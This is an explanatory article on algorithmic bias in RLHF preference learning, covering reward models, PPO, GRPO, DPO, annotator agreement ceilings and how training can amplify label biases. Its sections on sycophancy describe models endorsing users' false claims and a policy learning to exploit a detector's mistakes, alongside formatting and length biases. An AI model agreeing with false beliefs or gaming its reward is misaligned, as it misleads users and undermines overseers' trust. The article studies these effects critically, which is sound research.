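# Algorithmic bias in reward-based training, and whether it limits preference learning beyond annotator disagreement

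## From human comparisons to a trained model

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two or more answers is better. In its first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. This gives it fluency and knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that on comparisons. The comparison stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring model to human comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

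People disagree about many comparisons, so it is tempting to blame the people for whatever goes wrong. Some researchers think that is only part of the story. On their view the training method adds systematic errors of its own, and would add them even if every label were correct. The name for this is algorithmic bias, here in a statistical sense: a systematic gap between what training produces and a stated target, which remains when the labels contain no error. (In public debate the same words usually mean software that treats social groups unfairly. The two can overlap, but the statistical sense needs no social groups at all.)

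### Comparisons and the reward model

Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

The reference case is InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and then rank the model's answers. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of answers to compare.

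The steps are easier to follow in a much smaller example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). The prompt is "Please suggest a drink", and one answer suggests coffee while the other suggests tea. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 70 choose coffee.

To turn such choices into scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

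$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 0.85 gives 70% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The reward model is a model that gives an answer a numerical score, learned from comparisons. It is usually itself a language model, with a single number as output where the next-token prediction used to be. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

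$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A confident ranking produces a small loss if it matches the label and a large one if it contradicts it. At a reward gap of 2, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13. With 70 labels for coffee and 30 for tea, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(70/30), about 0.85, where the predicted chance of choosing coffee is 70%. So the fitted rewards reflect the size of the majority as well as its direction, provided the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

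Real reward models can come close to this ideal on familiar material. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared the probabilities implied by score gaps with the choices people made. The two matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

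Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss, so the reward model is not trained on the strength of the preference. Bai and colleagues threw out comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and gave all the others equal weight.

### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Human labels play no direct part at this stage. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a cost for straying:

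$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which policy training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

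The best policy for this objective is $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shifts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with higher reward. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often. The best policy then suggests coffee 70% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.25. As β grows very large, the share falls back towards 50%.

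Training climbs towards that solution by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model raise the objective fastest. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive it as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The algorithm samples an answer, subtracts the penalty from its reward, and raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to the resulting score. Practical methods subtract a baseline from the score before the update. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it makes individual gradient estimates vary less without changing their average.

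Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Generating answers is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates and limits how far those updates can move the policy. For every token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. With that value, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more probable. The baseline comes from a value model, a separate network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. A PPO run therefore holds four models in memory (policy, reference, reward and value). Labellers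 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by Shao and colleagues in 2024, does not use a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO averages its objective over the tokens of each answer, then over the group, and keeps PPO's clipping. It works with a learned reward model, but its best-known use is with verifiable rewards, which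 come from a check such as whether the final answer is correct or a test is passed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, skips both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from the best solution given above and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss in which the policy is the only unknown:

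$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[v(y_w) - v(y_l)]\big), \qquad v(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Developers can minimise the DPO loss on a fixed set of comparisons, much as they would train any classifier. For the two drinks, with unlimited data and a reference model that gives both drinks equal probability, DPO ends at the same 70% for β = 1 and 97% for β = 0.25.

### How often people agree

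InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group who produced no training data and had not passed the screening test. This group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed with each other about 63% of the time over roughly 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues, who reported this figure, called it poor and had not selected workers for agreement.

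A later paper by Xiao and colleagues cites the two studies for disagreement rates of 37% between annotators and 23% between annotators and researchers, but it has the two categories reversed. The 37% corresponds to Anthropic's study, where researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. The 23% matches the disagreement rate within InstructGPT's second group of annotators. The annotators whose labels trained the model disagreed 27% of the time.

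More expertise and more time have not changed the agreement rate much. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports written by AI systems. Over 5,651 comparisons, pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8%. These results don't show that expertise is unhelpful, because the task was also harder. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question to make the choice difficult. Agreement depends on the pair of answers as much as on the people comparing them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI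 project, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest.

### What disagreement limits

A reward model can be more than 73% accurate even if people agree only 73% of the time, although these figures are commonly read to mean that it can't. A short calculation shows how this is possible.

Suppose that on every comparison a share $q$ of people prefer the same answer. Two people drawn at random agree if both side with the majority or both with the minority, which has probability

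$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A perfect predictor of the majority matches a random person's label with probability $q$. Solving for $q$ in terms of the agreement rate $A$ gives $q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big)$, so 73% agreement allows accuracy of up to about 84%. The predictor matches a random person's label more often than another person would because it always sides with the majority. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel plans, uses the same kind of calculation for three options and derives a ceiling of 83.9% from 71.7% agreement.

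| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy against one person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labellers | 72.6% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | second group of labellers | 77.3% | 87% |
| *GDPval* | occupational experts | 71% | 82% |
| Lv and colleagues | experts on research reports | 71.4% | 83% |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | needs a rate within one group |

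The ceilings in the table are upper bounds because they assume that opinion splits the same way on every comparison, which it does not. If people were instead unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, two people would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%). But a perfect predictor would also score 73%, because it could do no better than chance on the even splits. The true ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

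*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives some evidence of how disagreement is spread across comparisons. In a subset of its data, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority label of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. If every comparison were either unanimous or a coin flip, pooling three labels would not have raised agreement. If every comparison had the same majority share, and the researchers were as reliable as the labellers, pooling should have raised it to about 78%. The observed figure suggests that, for this task at least, the second, more optimistic case is nearer the truth.

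This changes how to read some published results. InstructGPT's reward model predicted labels with 72.4% accuracy for the people whose labels it was trained on, and 69.6% for other people. The higher figure is about as good as one labeller predicting another, but may be 11 points below the highest accuracy possible. *GDPval*'s automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, which is 5 points below the rate at which experts agree with each other but perhaps 16 below the ceiling. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% as a practical upper bound, but it is one only in the coin-flip case. Their dataset records the experts' majority vote, and a perfect predictor could match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

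Pooling labels is less effective when opinion is closely divided. When 84% of people share a view, three labels reveal the majority 93% of the time and five labels 97%. When 55% share it, reaching 95% takes roughly 270 people. Small panels also overstate agreement. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of judgements on graphic design, uses the average share of the winning side among five raters as a ceiling for prediction. That ceiling is 74.1%, but five raters choosing between two options at random would average 69%.

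None of this sets an upper limit on the policy's performance. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would still match only 84% of individual labels, so the claim that preference learning has a limit of its own needs other evidence.

### Four things that look like disagreement

A label can look wrong because of random noise, a real difference between people, or a mistake that many people share. Any of these can also make the trained policy look wrong, and so can the training method.

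Label noise is random error that averages out as labels accumulate. The cleanest test for it is to ask the same person twice, because differences of taste between people cannot explain the result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days, on answers that drew on a user's stored history, and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If that were typical, a person's label would match their own settled view only about 80% of the time. The sample is small, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of around 11 points either way.

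Some inconsistencies are not this kind of noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that in 25 of these there was no preference to measure. For example, one annotator had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the person seemed to have built a preference on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. In a second dataset, the less consistent raters scored prompts as less harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100, and collecting more labels does not cancel errors that lean in one direction.

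Collecting more labels measures real disagreement more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets and reviewed samples of the disputed comparisons by hand. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. For example, when two models were asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other 53, and people disagreed about which answer they wanted. People also disagree because their values differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation within every country in how traditional or secular an answer people preferred.

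Developers can remove disagreement from a dataset without resolving it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people labelled each pair. The team kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They report an agreement score of 0.89 after this filtering, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed a score of 0.39 for an earlier dataset in the same series, with the discarded annotations put back. The two scores come from different rating tasks, so the gap is not all due to filtering, but readers can learn little from a high agreement score without knowing what the developers removed.

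Agreement rates do not show labelling errors that annotators share, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

Algorithmic bias is the systematic error that remains when the other three sources of error are absent. Suppose the 70 to 30 split over coffee and tea is exact, the labellers made no mistakes, and the reward gap is the correct 0.85. Any systematic departure from the target then comes from the training method.

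### Biased relative to what?

The word "bias" means nothing without a target, and the literature uses three.

One standard is the highest true reward, meaning what people value or what is correct, rather than the reward model's estimate of it. If coffee has the higher true reward, the ideal policy suggests coffee every time. This is the natural standard for mathematics or code, where a right answer is better than a wrong one. For open-ended requests, nobody can observe the true reward directly, so researchers have to use a stand-in such as fresh human judgements.

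Xiao and colleagues instead judge training by whether the model matches the population's preference proportions. If 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, the ideal policy suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. In their example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always names the favourite would not show this split.

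The narrowest target is the exact gradient of the stated objective. This test takes the reward and the KL penalty as given and checks only whether the algorithm's average update points in the direction of that gradient. The result doesn't show whether the objective is sensible.

The drinks example shows how much these standards can differ. With an even reference model and β = 0.25, exact gradient steps lead to a policy that suggests coffee 97% of the time. This policy has no bias relative to the gradient, but it suggests coffee 27 points more often than the population chooses it, and it still suggests tea slightly too often to maximize reward. Raising β to 1 lowers coffee's share to 70%, which matches the population's proportions but reduces average reward by about 0.23.

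## The view that labels carry the bias and training amplifies it

One response to the claim that training algorithms introduce bias is that all the bias originates in the labels. Raters slightly favour some feature of an answer, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation amplifies it.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose two answers are equally good, one of them uses bold text, and raters choose the bold one 55% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of log(55/45), about 0.2. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the best policy writes the bold one 69% of the time at β = 0.25 and 88% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it stays at 55%. Had the raters split evenly, the gap would be zero and no value of β would favour either answer. So the raters set the direction of the drift and the KL penalty sets its size. (Training enlarges the 70% majority for coffee in the same way,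 although nobody would call that majority an error, and some researchers blame the objective for this reason.)

### When agreement earns more than correction

The most developed version of the argument concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes it worse. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. Muscle can't turn into fat, so the model either agrees with the user or corrects them.

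The mean reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the reference model would write it:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)\mid \text{agree}] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)\mid \text{correct}]$$

If training is light (β is large), a positive gap makes the model endorse the false claim more often and a negative gap makes it do so less often. For training of any strength the exact change is

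$$\pi^*(\text{agree}) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ within each group, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a reference model that almost never agrees with the error, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is effectively safe from amplification. That is too generous when the KL penalty is weak. With the 55 to 45 lean and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, which takes a model from endorsing the false claim 2% of the time to 13%.

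Best-of-N selection produces the same drift without any training. The model writes N answers, and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Picking the better of two samples then raises agreement to 34%. In general, the change equals N times the covariance between agreement and $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, $U^{N-1}$ shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the outcome depends on whether agreement or correction is more common among those. This is good evidence that the optimiser does not cause the drift, since any method that selects for reward produces it.

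### From raters to the reward gap

The other half of the argument links the gap to the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative mean gap. Suppose nine in ten of them beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, because the fawning answers lose so heavily. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement. Once training is strong enough that β falls below about 10, however, agreement rises, because the fawning answers become rarer and the mildly popular ones remain. At β = 1, agreement goes from 50%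 to 57%. The mean gap is easy to measure, but at realistic strengths of training it can have the opposite sign to the change in agreement. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a few corrections with very high rewards win out under strong optimisation.

Real preferences never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The gap in fitted rewards still has the same sign as the raters' lean if the lean is large compared with the misfit. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, a lean of 56 to 44 is enough. With a larger misfit, the signs can differ. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted rewards favour correction.

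I think this bias, which the reward model appears to introduce, is milder than it looks. The raters in the example choose the agreeing answer in only 48% of the comparisons between agreement and correction, and the fitted model also predicts 48%. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry fit always reproduces the overall win rate between two groups of answers, even when it fits individual pairs badly.

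Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may find such answers kinder, and may also share the user's misconception and so choose what they believe. If they do share it, the lean towards agreement should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on public sites where users vote on replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

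### The test with 128 answers per prompt

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is by taking factual questions and adding either a user's tentative belief or a follow-up that contested the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored them. The answers written to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

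A reward model with no bias towards agreement or correction would score agreement higher on about half the prompts. These models score correction higher more often than not, but they still score agreement with the error higher on a large minority of prompts.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Agreement with users rose with N where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. A public model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the model it started from.

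These results support the link from reward to behaviour, but that link holds almost by construction, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. They don't test the link from raters to reward, because nobody measured what raters prefer on these prompts. The reward model has only 0.4 billion parameters and may fail to separate true claims from false ones, such as the claim that muscle turns into fat. Tone could also be a cause, since the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment.

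Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\Big)$$

If the reward for every agreeing answer is 0.2 too high, λ is 0.2. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. However, it is no less sycophantic than the reference model, so if that model endorsed 30% of false claims before training, the trained policy still endorses 30%. The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise both explicit and implicit agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but did not test it, although Papadatos and Freedman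 had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can control what the labels reward. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) began with about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers to their own questions. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 39% and 32%. The difference for emojis was tiny (0.73% and 0.62%). When GPT-4 was the judge, bold text appeared in 43% of winning answers and 17% of losing ones. Better answers may simply contain more formatting, so the team also built pairs that were identical except for one feature and had them judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but not by people. The model preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with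 emojis 87% of the time.

Next, the team removed every example containing the format from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and measured how often it preferred the formatted version of an answer. They then added a few comparisons in which the formatted answer always won.

| Added comparisons, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
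| none | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The last row involves at most about 500 comparisons. In every training example where only one answer had the format, that answer won, so a reward model that learned this faithfully would prefer the format almost every time. The experiment shows that a small number of labels can teach a bias, but gives no sign that the reward model exaggerated it.

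The 57.5% in the top row is harder to explain by bias in the labels, because no label in that dataset rewarded bold text. However, the figure comes from 200 pairs, so it is only about two standard errors from 50%. The reward model also started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used bold text heavily. The preference for bold may have come from the labels used to train that earlier model, or from somewhere else.

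Policy training amplified the preference for formatting. Starting from the same Llama model, DPO increased both bold text and lists with all four reward models tested, including the one trained without formatted examples. In a second experiment, which started from a model that used less formatting, PPO and an iterative form of DPO both produced more formatting than a single round of DPO. Both methods repeatedly generate new answers and score them, and adding a list is easier for a policy than improving the content.

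Better instructions might reduce the bias in the labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), developers told annotators to focus on substance and asked them to explain their choices. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as similarity to the prompt. These low percentages are encouraging, but annotators can only report the influences they notice.

### A taste for familiar text

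Familiarity is one influence that raters would be unlikely to notice. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference for the familiar helps explain mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time. For instance, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time.

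They model the reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for being probable under the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

(They also include a noise term, which does not affect the result.) Putting this reward into the usual solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

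Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which concentrates probability on answers that were already common. If the reference model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, then with α = 0.57 the most common joke's share rises to 72% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. This happens even if the reward model predicts the labels perfectly.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimated the value 0.57 from 6,874 pairs of answers in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same score for correctness, but the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the joke percentages illustrate the mechanism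 but do not predict its size. A more basic objection is that two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is probably also more predictable. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text may therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the log-odds of the favoured option exceeded 14, which means odds of over a million to one. If the reference model had preferred that option two to one, γ would have to be about 20 to produce such a gap. The paper traces the collapse to instruction tuning in general. Variety also does not always fall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse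 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human data they are supposed to match.

### Raters under strain

A newer proposal concerns the conditions in which raters work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that validate feelings first and leave practical advice for later. They have no preference data to show this, and their indirect evidence comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented disturbing material, heavy workloads and little psychological support.

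A small shift in the labels would grow in training, as an example with invented inputs shows. Suppose raters make 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 points. The overall preference for that answer moves from 50% to 53%, and buying more labels would not reduce that shift. At β = 0.1, training would then produce a policy that gives the validating answer 77% of the time.

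Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot on three public versions of one open model, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Testing the hypothesis itself requires either a controlled experiment on raters or records of what each rater saw and when. AI companies and their contractors hold those records.

### Where the proof stops

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Under those assumptions, any bias in the reward must come from the raters. But a reward model of limited size, trained on a finite sample, can overrate agreement even if the population of raters is unbiased. The proof therefore shows that biased labels are enough to cause amplified sycophancy, but not that they are the only cause.

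In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the bias comes from something other than the labels. They rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people. Across five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models' preferences were close to people's for lists and, on average, for flattery, but the models contradicted the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

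The labels that trained these reward models leaned the same way, at least for some features. When only one answer in a training pair had a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. Even a small lean can account for a lopsided result. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that has correctly learned a 54% preference will score the jargon-filled answer slightly higher every time, giving it a 100% win rate.

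This explanation cannot account for the opposite signs of the two correlations, because amplifying a mild dislike does not turn it into a liking. But different people labelled the training data and judged the rewritten answers, and the two groups may have had different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not ask the original labellers to judge the rewritten pairs, so their results cannot distinguish between bias that the reward models learned from the labels and bias that they added.

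## The view that the reward model adds its own bias

A reward model can be wrong even if every label accurately reports what someone preferred. Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined, a single score has to represent people who disagree, and the pretrained model underlying the reward model has biases before it is trained on any labels. More data fixes some of these faults but has no effect on others.

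### Different rewards that fit the same labels

Suppose every training comparison pairs a long, correct answer with a short, wrong one, and people choose the long, correct answer 88% of the time. The reward gap should then be 2, but the labels don't determine how to divide those 2 points between length and correctness.

| Points for correctness | Points for length | Predicted share choosing the long, correct answer in training | Predicted share choosing a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one |
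|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three rewards have the same loss, and a million more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many rewards explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

Training still produces only one of them. For example, the reward could be $w_C C + 2 w_L L$, where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer, $L$ is 1 for a long one, and the factor of 2 means that the network represents length twice as strongly. If both weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent moves $w_L$ twice as far as $w_C$, and training stops at $w_C = 0.4$ and $w_L = 0.8$. Length then contributes 1.6 of the 2 points, and the model predicts that only 23% of people would choose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one. Length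 is much easier to detect than correctness, so real reward models are likely to err in this direction too, although they use far more than two features.

More varied data would fix this. If 1% of comparisons pair a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one, and people again choose the correct answer 88% of the time, only the reward in the table's first row minimises the loss. But the reward that gives length 1.6 points has an average loss of 0.375, only slightly above the right one's 0.365, so a short training run may never correct it. If correctness and length always occur together in the data, a larger model can't determine which one people prefer, but it may represent correctness more strongly and so give it more weight. A model with no access to length could not reward it, though removing a feature from a reward is harder than it sounds.

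Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as the freedom to add a constant to every reward for a prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives another example: comparisons of average reward cannot show how a random reward varies around its mean, but most uses of the reward need only the mean. The scale of the reward does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, even though it keeps every ranking the same. In the two-drink example with β = 1, doubling the rewards raises coffee's share from 70% to 84%. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore train different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note.

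A related worry, that using a single label per pair biases the loss, seems overstated. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a 60 to 40 preference is recorded as an outright win. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that this causes bias. They calculate that estimating a fairly close split to within 10 points would take between 28 and 97 labels per pair, depending on the split and the confidence required. But their derivation assumes that the recorded label always matches the majority. When the split is 60 to 40, 40% of labels favor the minority choice, so the average loss over many similar pairs is correct. The error is ordinary label noise, which more data reduces.

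### One score for people who disagree

The rater's identity affects the label, but a standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each of the other answers.

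The reason is visible in the condition for the lowest loss. For every answer $a$, the number of wins that the model predicts must equal the number that the labels record:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, and the right side is larger for answers with higher Borda counts, so the two rankings must agree. The proof already assumes unlimited data.

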